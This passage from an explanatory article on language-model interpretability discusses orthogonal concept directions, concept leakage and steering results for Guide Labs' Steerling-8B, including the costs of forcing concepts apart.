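The directions can't all be orthogonal, since there are far more concepts than the model's 4,096 dimensions. This hardly matters for the labelled concepts, whose overlaps could in principle be as small as 0.015. But although the model is designed to separate concepts, it saves memory by building all the unlabelled directions from only 256 basis vectors, so a typical overlap among them is at least 0.06.

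If only December has a label, the penalty can even contaminate its direction. Suppose the activations contain December along $w_1$ and Christmas along $w_2$, with a correlation of 0.8, and training makes both the unlabelled part and the remainder completely uncorrelated with the December activation. Then everything in $h$ that varies with December has to go into December's direction, including the share of Christmas that December predicts. The result is

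$$K_{\text{December}} = w_1 + 0.8\,w_2$$

This is the same vector a researcher would get by averaging differences over randomly sampled texts. If Christmas also has a label, $K_{\text{December}}$ can be $w_1$. The large set of labels should therefore help, although real training never removes the covariance completely.

By the company's own measure, larger models trained with this method had less covariance between the labelled and unlabelled parts. In Steerling-8B, this covariance rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, reached 1.91 at the end and fell to 1.55 after a further stage called mid-training. In smaller models, the final phase of training alone reduced it by a factor of 3 to 10. Covariance, unlike correlation, also falls when the activations shrink. The trend with scale is encouraging but weak evidence that individual concepts became more separate.

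According to a forum post on the *Steerling-8B* release, training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't cause its decisions. The model's token scores are sums that include the concepts' contributions, which partly addresses this concern at the output. But a concept's direction can still carry information that its label doesn't mention, as in the December example. Guide Labs acknowledges this problem, which researchers call concept leakage.

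### How well Steerling-8B steers

Guide Labs tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model gave each output two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for the quality of the text. The last column of the table shows the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
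| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the text was worse. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, which the company links to less frequent concepts. It attributes both weaknesses to the fact that pretraining never exposed the model to an added direction. Having a direction for every concept was evidently not enough to make the model respond well to steering.

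Mid-training therefore included four short phases that trained the model to respond to steering. In a smaller trial, adding these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly by improving quality. Steering the final model scored about the same as prompting had before mid-training, but Guide Labs doesn't report a prompting score for the final model.

One of the losses in these phases could encourage side effects. It rewards the model for giving high probability to tokens that are especially common in passages labelled with the steered concept, compared with all passages. In the running example, Christmas appears in 90% of December texts and 50% of all texts, a ratio of 1.8, while the ratio for December itself is 2. "Christmas" could easily be included in the list of December tokens, and training would then reward the model for writing about Christmas when someone steers it towards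 December.

The scores cover only the target concept and the quality of the text, so they don't show whether this happened. The training data surely contained many correlated concepts, but Guide Labs didn't test how steering one changed the others. It did find one side effect when suppressing concepts. Subtracting a concept's contribution from the token scores raised the scores of tokens that the concept had been lowering. For example, suppressing the concept of academic and commercial publishing promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". The company fixed this by subtracting only the positive contributions.

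### What forced orthogonality costs

The main objection to these methods is that related concepts overlap for good reasons, so forcing them apart may discard useful information. Kirti and Zylberberg suggest this as one explanation for the lower accuracy with their first penalty. A network that must keep its classes orthogonal may lose subtle differences that help distinguish similar classes. They also note that classifiers tend towards evenly separated classes anyway, so the penalty could add little.

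The network had 512 dimensions for 100 classes, so lack of room can't explain the result. The penalty also fixes the lengths of the class averages, and this requirement, rather than separation, could have caused the damage. The two requirements weren't tested separately.

The objection is strongest when a network has fewer dimensions than concepts. Suppose the two-concept autoencoder has only one dimension for December and Christmas, which correlate at 0.8. If the concepts share the dimension, the network loses 10% of their combined variance. If it has to reserve the dimension for December, it can at best estimate Christmas from December, and it loses 18%.

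With two dimensions and a weight penalty of $L = 0.1$, forcing both the concept directions and the readouts to be orthogonal raises the total loss from 0.34 to 0.38. The increase comes entirely from larger weights, since the reconstruction error falls from 0.056 to 0.020. Forced separation therefore loses information in a narrow layer, but in a wide one it may only require somewhat larger weights.

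Guide Labs found a related drop in performance when it removed the remainder $\varepsilon$ from a smaller trial model, so that every prediction had to pass through the listed concepts. Accuracy fell from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, on which random guessing would score 25%. Steerling-8B keeps the remainder for this reason. Even 135,000 concepts seem to have left out something needed for prediction.

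Fraser and Wielopolski reply that only a few concepts need protection. They cite work that found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, only a small subset of which related to safety. Protecting a few concepts would take little room from the rest. Reserving 10 of GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions would raise the typical overlap among its other concepts by only about 0.3%.

I find this reply fairly convincing for storage, but the researchers tested it only in networks with a handful of dimensions and anchored at most two concepts at a time. They think that many anchors might compete with one another, and that a transformer might carry a concept around the anchored layer through its other connections. They also had to vary the strength of each penalty during training because no fixed setting worked well.

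Even if training separates the directions for December and Christmas, steering toward December can still activate the concept of Christmas, because later layers can use December as evidence for Christmas. This weakens the objection that separation destroys real relations, since the network can keep the relation in its readouts, but it also means that some of the side effect remains.

Nonlinear layers also complicate steering. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of steering vectors that each worked well for one task but, when added together, steered a language model towards an unrelated task. He also trained a single vector that steered for four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt optimized these vectors to have these effects, so the effects of ordinary concept directions may be much more predictable. But the results show that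 separate directions are not guaranteed to have separate effects, even when training has kept a model's concepts perfectly apart.
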